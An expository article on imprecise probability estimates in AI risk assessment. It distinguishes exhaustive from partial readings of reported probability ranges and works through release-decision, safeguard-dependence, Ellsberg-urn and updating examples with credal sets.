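# Exhaustive and partial readings of imprecise probability estimates in AI risk assessment

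## Sets of probabilities and the decisions they inform

An imprecise probability estimate is a range, or more generally a set, of probabilities given instead of a single number. Estimates of AI risk often take this form. For example, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

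Such a range causes trouble when somebody has to act on it. Suppose an estimator (an expert, a panel, a company, or an AI model that issues probabilities) tells the board of an AI developer that the probability of catastrophe from releasing a new system lies between 0.1% and 2%. That range may be everything the estimator thinks, or the estimator may hold a further view within those limits, for instance that the true figure is very probably near the bottom. The board could have good reason to act differently in these two cases, but the estimate is worded the same way in both.

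### Degrees of belief and credal sets

Probability here means degree of belief, or how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains an old way to define this through betting. A person's probability for an event is 2% if they are equally willing to take either side of a bet that wins 98 cents if the event happens and loses 2 cents if it does not. Some philosophers instead think of a degree of belief as whatever psychological state plays the right part in decisions, assertions and reasoning, which keeps the same arithmetic but allows for beliefs that no bet would reveal.

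The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins 10 with probability 0.2 and loses 1 otherwise has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Textbook decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected value, assuming the payoffs measure how much each outcome matters. This rule requires a single probability for each outcome, which an estimator who reports a range has not supplied.

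Such an estimator has supplied a credal set, the philosopher Isaac Levi's term for a set of probability distributions that together represent uncertain belief. Each distribution is complete and precise, and obeys the ordinary laws of probability. People often picture a credal set as a committee in one person's head, where every member has an exact opinion and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes.

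The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives to A, and the upper probability is the largest. (Strictly they are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, in case the set has no smallest or largest member.) One relation connects them:

upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not A)

The upper probability of A and the lower probability of "not A" sum to 1, because the member of the set that assigns A the highest probability must assign "not A" the lowest. In the board's case, the upper probability of catastrophe is 0.02, so the lower probability of no catastrophe is 0.98. The lower probability of catastrophe is 0.001, so the upper probability of no catastrophe is 0.999.

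For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set without gaps is an interval. With more events, the set contains more information than the separate intervals do. If one knows nothing about a coin's bias, for example, heads and tails each get the interval from 0 to 1. Those intervals alone don't show that the two probabilities must add up to 1, although every member of the credal set satisfies that constraint. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the interval for an event as an adequate picture of someone's belief about it. A board that receives only "0.1% to 2%" has a summary of the credal set, which may leave out how the event's probability relates to those of other events.

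Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, already advise evaluators of AI systems to report in this way. They suggest that an evaluator might put the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, where a bolder one would say 40%. They interpret the range as the evaluator's belief, given the available knowledge, that this outcome is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one toss. They also want evaluators to note how strong that knowledge is, since the range alone does not convey it.

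An AI model can also be the estimator. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) starts from the set of models that explain the data nearly as well as the best one, with a cut-off α that sets how close they must come. Together, these models' predictions determine a lower and an upper probability for each answer. As α approaches 0, the set grows to include every possible distribution, while at α = 1 only the best-fitting predictions remain. The width of the range therefore depends partly on the data and partly on the choice of α.

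### Why estimators report a set

The most obvious reason to use a set of probabilities is that evidence is scarce. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who has never seen the coin may both say the probability of heads is one half, but only the first has much evidence for it. A credal set can show this difference by containing only the value 0.5 for the first person and a wide interval for the second.

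A 2026 issue brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the same idea to AI catastrophe, where there is little empirical evidence and uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness. It uses the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side and at most four sides have a star, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. An expert asked for a single number might say 1/3, based on the visible sides, but that requires guessing what is on the hidden ones.

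Evidence can also be plentiful but conflicting. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the gap between their estimates does not come from a lack of testimony. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends credal sets for both scarce and conflicting data. The width of a range is therefore a poor guide to how much the estimator knows. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to shape the theory, tentatively proposed width as a measure of how much evidence there is, but the example of the two witnesses counts against this.

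Panels may also use sets of probabilities because their members disagree. The usual remedy is to average the members' probabilities, but the average can commit the panel to something every member rejects. Suppose two experts both think that two safeguards fail independently. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The average for each failure is 1/2, so independence would require a probability of 1/4 that both fail. But the experts' own probabilities that both fail are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. The failures are therefore dependent in the averaged distribution, although both experts consider them independent. A set containing both experts' distributions avoids this.

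Ranges also arise when an estimator has exact probabilities for the parts of a problem but does not know how those parts are related. Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, and the estimator gives the failures probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. If the estimator knows nothing about how the failures are related, the probability that both occur could be anything from 0 to 0.02. If the estimator is also sure that one failure never makes the other less likely, the lower bound rises to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which gives the board's range of 0.1% to 2%.

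An estimate may also be imprecise simply because someone lacked the time to narrow it. In a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global problems, the host Rob Wiblin said he had not spent long estimating his probability of a very bad outcome from AI, and guessed more than 10% and less than 90%. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, would probably have given the same range. Wiblin was content with that range because the exact figure hardly affected day-to-day decisions. That is a good reason to stop if it is true, since narrowing a range is unnecessary when the same action is best at every probability within it.

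### Risk thresholds and safety cases

Risk thresholds give probability estimates a formal role in AI risk management decisions. A threshold sets the maximum acceptable estimated risk, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI company using a threshold compares its estimate with it before a major decision. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again.

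Comparing a range with a threshold gives a clear answer only when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. The board's range of 0.1% to 2% would pass a threshold of 3% and fail one of 0.05%, but it neither passes nor fails a threshold of 1%, which falls inside the range.

Developers of the most capable AI systems mostly avoid this difficulty by using another kind of limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually set capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures once a model can do certain things. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but someone still has to judge whether a given capability, with given safeguards, leaves an acceptable risk, and that depends on how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds, but advise against basing decisions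 on risk thresholds alone while risk estimates remain so unreliable.

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated context. British regulators first formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who insist that a proper safety case accompanies a system from early design to retirement. For advanced AI, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe a document with four components, which are objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer writes it, a reviewer examines it, and the people who decide on deployment receive it. The objective can be a risk threshold. In one of their sketches, the developer must show that the system's yearly probability of causing an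 event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million. An argument for such a claim needs a probability estimate, which may well be a range.

### A release decision

A small example shows what a range can leave open. All its numbers are invented. The board has three options: release the system to everyone, release it to a limited group of users, or hold it back. Let p be the probability that a full release would end in catastrophe. Full release brings a benefit of 1, and a catastrophe would cost 100. Limited release brings a benefit of only 0.3 and cuts the expected loss to a fifth, because fewer people can misuse the system and the developer can withdraw it sooner. Holding back brings nothing and risks nothing. The expected values are then:

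- full release: 1 − 100p
- limited release: 0.3 − 20p
- holding back: 0

The estimator reports that p lies between 0.001 and 0.02.

Full release beats limited release when 1 − 100p > 0.3 − 20p, or p < 0.00875. Limited release beats holding back when 0.3 − 20p > 0, or p < 0.015. So full release is best when p is below 0.00875, limited release is best between 0.00875 and 0.015, and holding back is best above 0.015, with ties at the two thresholds.

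| p | Full release | Limited release | Holding back | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.00875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | Full and limited tie |
| 0.012 | −0.2 | 0.06 | 0 | Limited release |
| 0.015 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | Limited and holding back tie |
| 0.02 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | Holding back |

Both crossing points fall inside the reported range, and each of the three options is best somewhere in it, so the report does not settle the choice. Wiblin could be unconcerned by a far wider range because little depended on it, but the board's decision depends on where the probability lies within a span of less than two percentage points.

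The expected values also form ranges, from −1 to 0.9 for full release and from −0.1 to 0.28 for limited release. Because the same p applies to both options, the board can legitimately compare them at each value of p, but not the best figure for one with the worst figure for the other. The advantage of full over limited release is 0.7 − 80p, which falls from 0.62 at the lowest value of p to −0.9 at the highest.

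Picking a number from the middle of the range does not settle the board's decision either. Limited release is best at the ordinary midpoint, 0.0105. Someone who thinks about small probabilities in terms of ratios might prefer the geometric mean, the square root of 0.001 × 0.02, which is about 0.0045. Full release is best at that value. The reported range gives no reason to prefer either number, because a credal set does not assign weights to its members. A board that picks one therefore adds a belief that the estimator did not report.

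The estimator may have a further opinion about where p lies within the reported range of 0.001 to 0.02. If the estimator thinks p is below 0.008, full release has the highest expected value at every remaining probability, and if the estimator thinks p is above 0.016, holding back does. The reported range is consistent with either opinion, and with having no further opinion. There are rules for choosing in the last case, but the board would want to know which of the three cases applies before using one.

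## The exhaustive and the partial reading defined

An estimator who reports a range may or may not hold a further opinion inside it. Peter Walley raised this issue about credal sets in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a credal set an exhaustive description of a person's beliefs if it captures all and only their dispositions to bet, and a partial one if it captures just some of them. According to the encyclopedia, Walley stressed this distinction and suggested that most models are not exhaustive.

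Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, writes that lower and upper values "need not be maximally precise". They may be bounds on values that the person could state more precisely, just as 400 and 300 BC are correct but loose bounds on Aristotle's lifetime.

### Prices for a bet

Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if the board's new system causes a catastrophe. The ticket is only a device for expressing beliefs, since nobody could collect after some catastrophes. An estimator with an exact probability of 0.5% has a single price, $5, for buying and selling. An estimator who reports 0.1% to 2% has two prices, and will buy below $1 and sell above $20. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* credits this idea of separate buying and selling prices to C. A. B. Smith and, independently, Peter Williams.

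Suppose someone offers the estimator $8 for the ticket. The reported range does not determine whether to sell. On the exhaustive reading, the estimator's beliefs do not determine it either. On the partial reading, the estimator may be ready to sell because they think the probability is below 0.8%, a belief they have not reported.

Having no opinion about the $8 offer is different from refusing it. Wheeler points out that a person is not obliged to buy or sell at prices between the two limits, but is not obliged to abstain either. Having no opinion is also different from being indifferent. An estimator whose probability is exactly 0.8% is indifferent at $8 and would sell if the offer went up by ten cents, while an estimator with no opinion anywhere between $1 and $20 would still have none at $8.10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this insensitivity to small improvements to distinguish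 people who cannot compare two options from people who value them equally.

### Reported sets and belief sets

Let S be the credal set that the estimator reports, and let B be the credal set that represents everything the estimator believes about the matter. B may contain many distributions or only one. The two readings are then:

- exhaustive reading: B = S
- partial reading: B ⊆ S, meaning that every distribution in B is also in S

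A person with more opinions has a smaller set, because each opinion rules out some distributions. The partial reading also allows B and S to be equal, so it leaves open whether the estimator has unstated opinions.

A reported set that contains B is an outer set. If S is the board's range, it is an outer set whether B is a narrower range inside it or the single value 0.004. Every value in S is below 3%, so every value in B is too, whichever reading is right. The readings differ on claims that hold for some values in S but not others, such as the claim that the probability is below 0.00875, the point at which limited release becomes better than full release. On the exhaustive reading, the estimator has no view on this claim, while on the partial reading, the board cannot tell whether the estimator has one.

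Estimators can also report an outer set unintentionally because of the form their report takes. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) describes someone who makes three judgements about a football match: the home team is no more likely to win than not, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a defeat. The distributions that fit all three judgements give a win a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a defeat between 0 and 1/3.

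If the person reports only those three intervals, the report leaves out part of their belief, even though that belief was never a single distribution. The intervals allow a larger set of distributions, including one with 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a defeat, although the person thinks a win is at least as likely as a draw. A bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw therefore has a lowest expected value of −1/6 under the intervals, compared with 0 under the original judgements.

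An inner set satisfies S ⊆ B, the reverse of the condition for an outer set. An estimator who lists only some of the distributions they take seriously has reported an inner set. Suppose the estimator works through three scenarios for the release and reports the resulting probabilities of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.2% as examples, while also taking 3% seriously. A board that mistook the list for an outer set would conclude that the estimator puts the risk at 1.2% or less, when it can conclude only that the estimator does not rule out 1.2%. An inner set can understate the estimator's uncertainty but never overstate it, and the reverse is true of an outer set. Mistaking an inner set for an outer one is therefore the more dangerous error for a board worried about underestimating the risk.

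In a 2019 chapter on computer simulation, the philosopher Seamus Bradley describes a proposal of this kind by Stainforth and colleagues. They suggested treating the range of results from a collection of models as a "non-discountable envelope" of values that nobody can dismiss as impossible. Values outside the envelope may also be possible. These are values of a modelled quantity, not probabilities, but the same caution applies.

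Some reports are neither outer nor inner sets. Suppose an estimator knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, thinks these equally likely, and reports only those two figures. The estimator's own probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2, which is not on the list. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, gives another reason not to treat a list of possible chances as a set of beliefs. After a long run of tosses that mostly land heads, a person's belief should move towards 2/3, but the list of possible chances stays the same. The estimator could instead report the whole interval from 1/3 to 2/3, which contains 1/2 and so would be an outer set.

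### Imprecisely known and indeterminate belief

Isaac Levi's distinction between imprecise and indeterminate probabilities is easy to confuse with Walley's distinction. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) calls probabilities imprecise when a set of distributions lists rival hypotheses about the one distribution a person really holds. He borrows an image from the statistician I. J. Good, in which the belief is inside a black box and the set contains the box's possible contents. Levi calls a belief indeterminate when the set is the belief itself, because the person regards several distributions as permissible for working out expected values. An indeterminate belief can come from a clear judgment that the evidence does not justify a definite number, rather than from confusion.

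Good may not have held the view associated with this image. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Good's writings leave it unclear whether the precise distribution in the box is part of a person's beliefs or only an aid to calculation.

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, illustrates the two cases. Someone given five seconds to estimate the probability that 1,000 fair coin tosses produce 425 heads might answer "less than 1%" because there is no time to be more exact. This is like weighing a marble on a poor scale. An indeterminate belief is more like a cloud, which has no sharp edge and so has no exact mass for even a perfect instrument to measure. Lyon adds that the two explanations are compatible, because a person can have poor access to an indeterminate belief.

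Levi's contrast is about what B is like, and Walley's is about how S relates to B. The two cross-cut, as these invented reports of a catastrophe probability show:

| | S equals B (exhaustive reading correct) | S is larger than B (only partial reading correct) |
|---|---|---|
| **B is precise** | Believes 0.4%, reports 0.4% | Believes 0.4%, reports 0.1% to 2% |
| **B is indeterminate** | Belief spans 0.1% to 2%, reports 0.1% to 2% | Belief spans 0.1% to 0.8%, reports 0.1% to 2% |

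An estimator who gives a partial report may have an indeterminate belief and be reporting it loosely, so a partial report does not imply a hidden precise number. Levi allows for this, since people may not know what is in their own black box even when it contains several permissible distributions. Walley also thinks that bounds on a probability can be loose without there being an exact probability between them, and that in most problems it makes no useful sense to suppose there is one. The bounds on Aristotle's lifetime are similar. Historians can tighten them from 400 and 300 BC to 384 and 322 BC, but never to a single moment, because he was alive for decades.

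The table also shows that a range can be exhaustive only if the belief behind it is indeterminate, since an exhaustive report of a precise belief must be a single number. This follows because B includes everything the estimator believes, even beliefs the estimator cannot access. If B included only dispositions to bet, a precise belief hidden from its holder might not affect B, and that person's range could be exhaustive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the distinction by betting, which may be why it says the distinction cuts across Levi's without adding this restriction. The restriction doesn't settle whether an indeterminate belief can be rational.

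### Gaps in the evidence and in the list of outcomes

An exhaustive report fully describes the estimator's beliefs, but the evidence behind those beliefs may have large gaps. An outside expert who has not seen a developer's test results can still report everything they believe, while an insider who has read every result may report only a loose range.

In an example from Lyon, an urn contains 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportion. A person's probability that a randomly drawn ball is blue therefore runs from 0 to 0.7. A usually trustworthy friend says that there are between 30 and 60 blue balls, which narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. Then an even more trustworthy friend convinces the person that the first friend was lying, and the range goes back to roughly 0 to 0.7. Each of these ranges could have been exhaustive at the time, so narrowing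 a range in response to new evidence doesn't show that the earlier report was partial.

Both readings also depend on a list of possible outcomes, and neither guarantees that the list is complete. Every distribution in a credal set divides a total probability of 1 among the listed outcomes, which leaves nothing for an outcome that the estimator has not thought of. Walley expects lists to be incomplete in practice, and describes a user of an expert system who discovers a missing possibility partway through and has to add it. Levi argues that nobody ever reaches a finest possible list. In his view, people work with the hypotheses that interest them and assume that they could consistently extend their judgements to a larger set.

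Suppose the board's estimator considered two routes to catastrophe, deliberate misuse and loss of control over the system, and put everything else under "no catastrophe". The upper probability of 2% then covers only those two routes. The report can still be exhaustive, because the estimator has no beliefs about a route that never came to mind. Adding "any other route" to the list helps only if the estimator has some idea how likely it is. If the upper probability for other routes is 1%, the upper probability of catastrophe could be as high as 3%. If the estimator has no idea how likely other routes are, we can't infer much about the overall risk from the 2% limit.

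### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem is a good test of these definitions. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone who draws a ball at random might report a probability of 1/3 for red and anything from 0 to 2/3 for blue, with yellow making up the rest.

That report is exhaustive for a person with no further opinion about the number of blue balls, and partial for a person who suspects how the urn was filled. If the second person thinks blue balls were scarce and at most 20 went in, their probability for blue ranges only from 0 to 2/9. If they think a fair coin toss decided whether each of the 60 balls was blue or yellow, B contains a single distribution, with 1/3 for each colour. In either case, they could still truthfully report 0 to 2/3 as the limits set by the urn's known contents.

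Ellsberg's problem is famous for the choices that people make between two pairs of bets. In Levi's version each bet pays $100:

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, although some experiments suggest this pattern is less common than researchers usually assume. No single distribution can justify both preferences. Preferring I to II requires P(red) > P(blue). Preferring IV to III requires P(blue) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(blue) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

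The philosopher Katie Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, argues that a set of distributions can make the Ellsberg choices rationally permissible only if it represents genuinely indeterminate belief. If the set were a list of guesses about one hidden distribution, the person ought to maximise expected value under that distribution, whichever it was, and no distribution makes both preferences correct. A person therefore can't defend the Ellsberg choices by saying that they don't know their own exact probabilities.

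If a person's belief is indeterminate, some permissible distributions favour I and others favour II, so the person may choose either. The same is true of III and IV, and Levi sees no obligation to rely on the same distribution in both choices. This does not explain why so many people definitely prefer I and IV, and Steele accepts that the explanation needs something more. Caution is one candidate, because I and IV have the better worst case in their pairs. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for I and 0 for II, and 2/3 for IV and 1/3 for III.

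Even if the choices reveal an indeterminate belief, they don't show whether the reported range is exhaustive. Someone who is sure that the urn holds between 15 and 45 blue balls gives blue a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Their B is smaller than S, but it still contains some distributions that put blue above 1/3 and others that put it below, so I and IV remain permissible. For the person who thinks there are at most 20 blue balls, I beats II and III beats IV under every distribution in B. The person who imagines the coin tosses is indifferent between the bets in each pair. They could also choose I and IV, but adding one cent to the prize for II or III would make them switch to that bet.

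Al-Najjar and Weinstein, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people choose I and IV because they treat the odds as something the other side can manipulate. Someone who offers a bet on blue may know that there are few blue balls, and someone who offers a bet on red or yellow may know that there are few yellow ones. A person who thinks this way can have precise probabilities and still choose I and IV, because each offer is evidence about the urn. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, these choices are not good evidence of indeterminate belief, but this does not affect Steele's argument about what a set must represent to justify them.

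### A group and its members

A set can be exhaustive for a group but partial for each member. Suppose one panellist puts the probability of catastrophe at exactly 0.3%, another puts it at exactly 1.5%, and the panel reports "0.3% to 1.5%" as its shared position. The report may be exhaustive for the panel, which has no common opinion that would narrow the range. For each panellist it is an outer set, because it contains their precise estimate and other values too. A reader therefore has to decide whose beliefs B represents before judging whether S equals B. If a panel of fifty published only these two opinions as examples, the two figures could be an inner set for that panel.

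An example from Walley's 1999 paper shows how little a shared position can convey about the people who share it. In everyday terms, two people are comparing tickets that give a week in the mountains or a week at the sea, depending on the toss of a bent coin. One person thinks heads is more likely and prefers the mountains, while the other thinks tails is more likely and prefers the sea. Both would rather have a ticket that gives the mountains for heads and the sea for tails than the reverse, since each would then get their favourite prize in the case they expect. Two other tickets give the mountains either way and the sea either way. Each person has a complete ranking of the four tickets, but they disagree about every other comparison, so the group's common position preserves only the one they agree on.

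Walley also proves that no set of probabilities, combined with a separate set of values for the prizes, can represent just this one shared preference. If the group's sets include both people's probabilities and both people's values, they also allow combinations that neither person holds, such as thinking heads more likely while preferring the sea. Under that combination the opposite ticket is better, so the sets no longer support the comparison the two people agree on. Walley adds that the same shared preference could describe one person who had analysed the problem both ways and could not decide which analysis to accept. That person's whole opinion could be this single comparison.

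## What follows from a set of stated constraints

Estimators usually state a few judgements, such as "this is at most 2% likely" or "misuse is more likely than loss of control", rather than specifying a credal set directly. Natural extension is the standard method for working out what these judgements imply about other questions. It gives every conclusion the judgements support and no others.

### Natural extension

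The first step is to write each judgement as a constraint on a probability distribution. "A is at most 2% likely" becomes P(A) ≤ 0.02, and "A is at least as likely as B" becomes P(A) ≥ P(B). The distributions that satisfy all the constraints form a credal set. The last step is to find the smallest and largest values that any distribution in this set gives to the event or bet of interest. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that with finitely many outcomes and judgements this step is a linear program, a common type of optimisation problem.

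Natural extension can also be understood in terms of prices. If an estimator has said how much they would pay for certain bets, it gives the highest price that those answers commit them to paying for a new bet. Suppose someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and up to 20 cents for the same kind of ticket on B, where A and B can't both happen. The two tickets together pay $1 if either happens, so this person should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on "A or B".

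Suppose natural extension over S, the set of distributions that satisfy the judgements, gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.2 on the probability of some event. On the exhaustive reading, the estimator has no opinion on whether the probability is above or below 0.15. On the partial reading, the estimator must accept at least these bounds, but their full belief set B may give narrower bounds within this range.

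Beliefs in this sense include consequences the estimator has not noticed. Walley regards consistency of this kind as a norm and thinks it unlikely to describe intuitive reasoning accurately. Someone who gives each of two safeguards at most a 0.1 probability of failing must accept a probability of at most 0.2 that at least one will fail, even if they never added the figures. If they report 0.3 as the upper probability of at least one failure, that bound is correct but loose, and natural extension tightens it to 0.2.

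Judgements can also contradict each other. If the same person also says that the probability of at least one failure is 0.25 or more, no distribution satisfies all the judgements and S is empty. Troffaes shows that this happens exactly when the estimator's prices guarantee a loss. With $1 tickets, this person would pay almost 25 cents for a ticket on "at least one safeguard fails" and sell a ticket on each failure for just over 10 cents. They would start almost 5 cents down and could not recover it, because whenever the ticket they bought paid out, they would owe at least as much on the tickets they sold. On either reading, they have to give up one of the judgements.

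When the judgements are consistent, there need not be an unknown exact number between the bounds. Pedersen and Wheeler give the example of a pre-election poll in *Demystifying Dilation*. The lower probability of support for one of two candidates is the share of voters who pledge to vote for that candidate, and the upper probability is the share who have not pledged to vote for the opponent. The gap comes from undecided voters, so it would remain even if the pollster knew everyone's attitude perfectly.

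### Walley's football match

The three football judgements from the previous section can be written as w ≤ 1/2, w ≥ d and d ≥ l, where w, d and l are the home team's probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The probabilities must add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. One can therefore plot each distribution as a point on a plane, where the constraints enclose a triangle.

Each corner of the triangle is a point where two of the constraints hold exactly. If w = 1/2 and w = d, the corner is (1/2, 1/2, 0). If w = 1/2 and d = l, it is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). If all three probabilities are equal, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The lowest and highest expected values of any bet occur at corners, so checking these three distributions is enough to find them. They give the three intervals from the previous section.

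If the estimator publishes only those intervals, a reader who applies natural extension gets a larger shape with five corners. At one of the new corners a draw is more likely than a win, and at the other a loss is more likely than a draw. The table shows what each corner implies for a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw, and for the probability of a win given that the team did not lose, which is w / (w + d).

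| Corner (win, draw, loss) | Satisfies the three judgements? | Expected value of the bet | Probability of a win given no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | Yes | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | No | −1/6 | 2/5 |
| (5/12, 1/4, 1/3) | No | 1/6 | 5/8 |

Reporting only the intervals lowers the bet's worst expected value from 0 to −1/6, as the previous section showed. It also lowers the smallest probability of a win given no loss from 1/2 to 2/5. Both figures fall because the intervals omit the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw. That judgement guarantees the higher figures, and no pair of separate intervals for "win" and "draw" can express it.

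The interval report is therefore partial even if the three judgements were everything the person believed about the match. A reader who took it as exhaustive would wrongly conclude that the person had no view on whether a win was at least as likely as a draw. Walley points out that readers can't tell from the intervals alone whether the belief behind them is the triangle, the larger shape or some other set. Readers could misread an AI risk estimator in the same way if the estimator thinks misuse is at least as likely as loss of control but publishes only a range for each. Publishing the comparison as well would avoid the problem.

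### Two safeguards with unknown dependence

Suppose an AI system has two safeguards, a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a monitor that checks the system's answers. The estimator judges that each fails against a given attack with probability 0.1, and states nothing about how the failures are related. Let β be the probability that both fail. The probabilities of the four possible outcomes are then:

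- both fail: β
- only the filter fails: 0.1 − β
- only the monitor fails: 0.1 − β
- neither fails: 0.8 + β

None of these can be negative, so β must lie between 0 and 0.1. Every value in that range gives a valid distribution, so S contains one distribution for each. If the failures were independent, β would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a tenth of the upper bound.

For any two events with probabilities p and q, the general rule is:

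max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper bound holds because the two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one happens is p + q − P(both), which can't exceed 1. For two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1, the lower bound is 0, but if each failed with probability 0.6, it would be 0.2.

At β = 0, no attack beats both safeguards, while at β = 0.1, every attack that beats the filter also beats the monitor, so the monitor adds no protection. Adding a third safeguard with the same failure probability would leave the upper bound at 0.1, because all three could share one weakness, whereas assuming independence would cut the estimate to 0.001. Layered-defence models of AI catastrophe are therefore very sensitive to their assumptions about dependence, and a worst-case calculation for a safety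 case would have to use 0.1.

Some questions have exact answers even though β is unknown. The expected number of failures is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 under every distribution in S. It also equals the probability that at least one safeguard fails, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.2, plus the probability that both fail, which ranges from 0 to 0.1. The sum is always 0.2 because one probability falls by as much as the other rises. A reader who only added the two ranges could miss this and conclude that the expected number lies anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. Walley makes the same point about two fair coin tosses with an unknown connection, where the expected number of heads is exactly 1.

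Further judgements about dependence narrow the range for β. If the estimator thinks the monitor is no more likely than not to fail when the filter does, β is at most 0.05. If they also think that neither failure makes the other less likely, β is at least 0.01. If an estimator reported only the two failure probabilities, the partial reading allows that they hold both opinions, while the exhaustive reading implies that they hold neither. Assuming independence would give a single value for β, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that choosing any particular relationship goes beyond evidence that contains no information about how the two events interact.

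### Updating a credal set

The usual way to update a credal set is to update every distribution in it by Bayes' rule and collect the results. Distributions that assigned the evidence zero probability drop out. In one of Walley's examples, someone sees unhappy spectators leaving the football ground, a sight twice as likely if the home team did not win. Applying Bayes' rule to the three corners of the triangle lowers the probability range for a win from [1/3, 1/2] to [1/5, 1/3].

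This method is safe on the partial reading, because if B lies inside S before the update, the updated B lies inside the updated S. A reader who updates a reported outer set therefore still has an outer set, though it may be much wider than the estimator's own updated belief.

Updating can also make intervals a less adequate summary. Before the update, intervals for the separate and joint failures described the set completely. Suppose the estimator then learns only that at least one safeguard failed. The probability that both failed now ranges from 0 to 1, and the probabilities that only the filter failed and that only the monitor failed each range from 0 to 1/2. Every distribution in the updated set makes the two single failures equally likely, but the intervals also allow distributions that don't, such as one that gives 1/2 to "both", 1/2 to "only the filter" and 0 to "only the monitor".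 Walley shows the same loss with a pair of coin tosses.

### How evidence can widen a range

Before anyone tests the filter, every distribution in S gives the monitor a 0.1 probability of failing. If the filter then fails, the monitor's probability of failing becomes β / 0.1. If the filter holds, it becomes (0.1 − β) / 0.9.

| β | Relationship between the failures | Monitor fails, given that the filter failed | Monitor fails, given that the filter held |
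|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never occur together | 0 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 | Independent | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | Often occur together | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | Always occur together | 1 | 0 |

Learning that the filter failed widens the probability from exactly 0.1 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Learning that the filter held widens it less, to between 0 and about 0.11. This is called dilation, which occurs when every possible result of an inquiry widens the range for some event.

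Dilation can occur only if the estimator leaves open how the event and the evidence depend on each other. Pedersen and Wheeler build on a 1993 theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman. Whenever dilation occurs, the event and the evidence are negatively correlated under a distribution that gives the lowest updated probability, and positively correlated under one that gives the highest. The first and last rows of the table show these two distributions. If S contained only the independent distribution, the range of probabilities would not widen.

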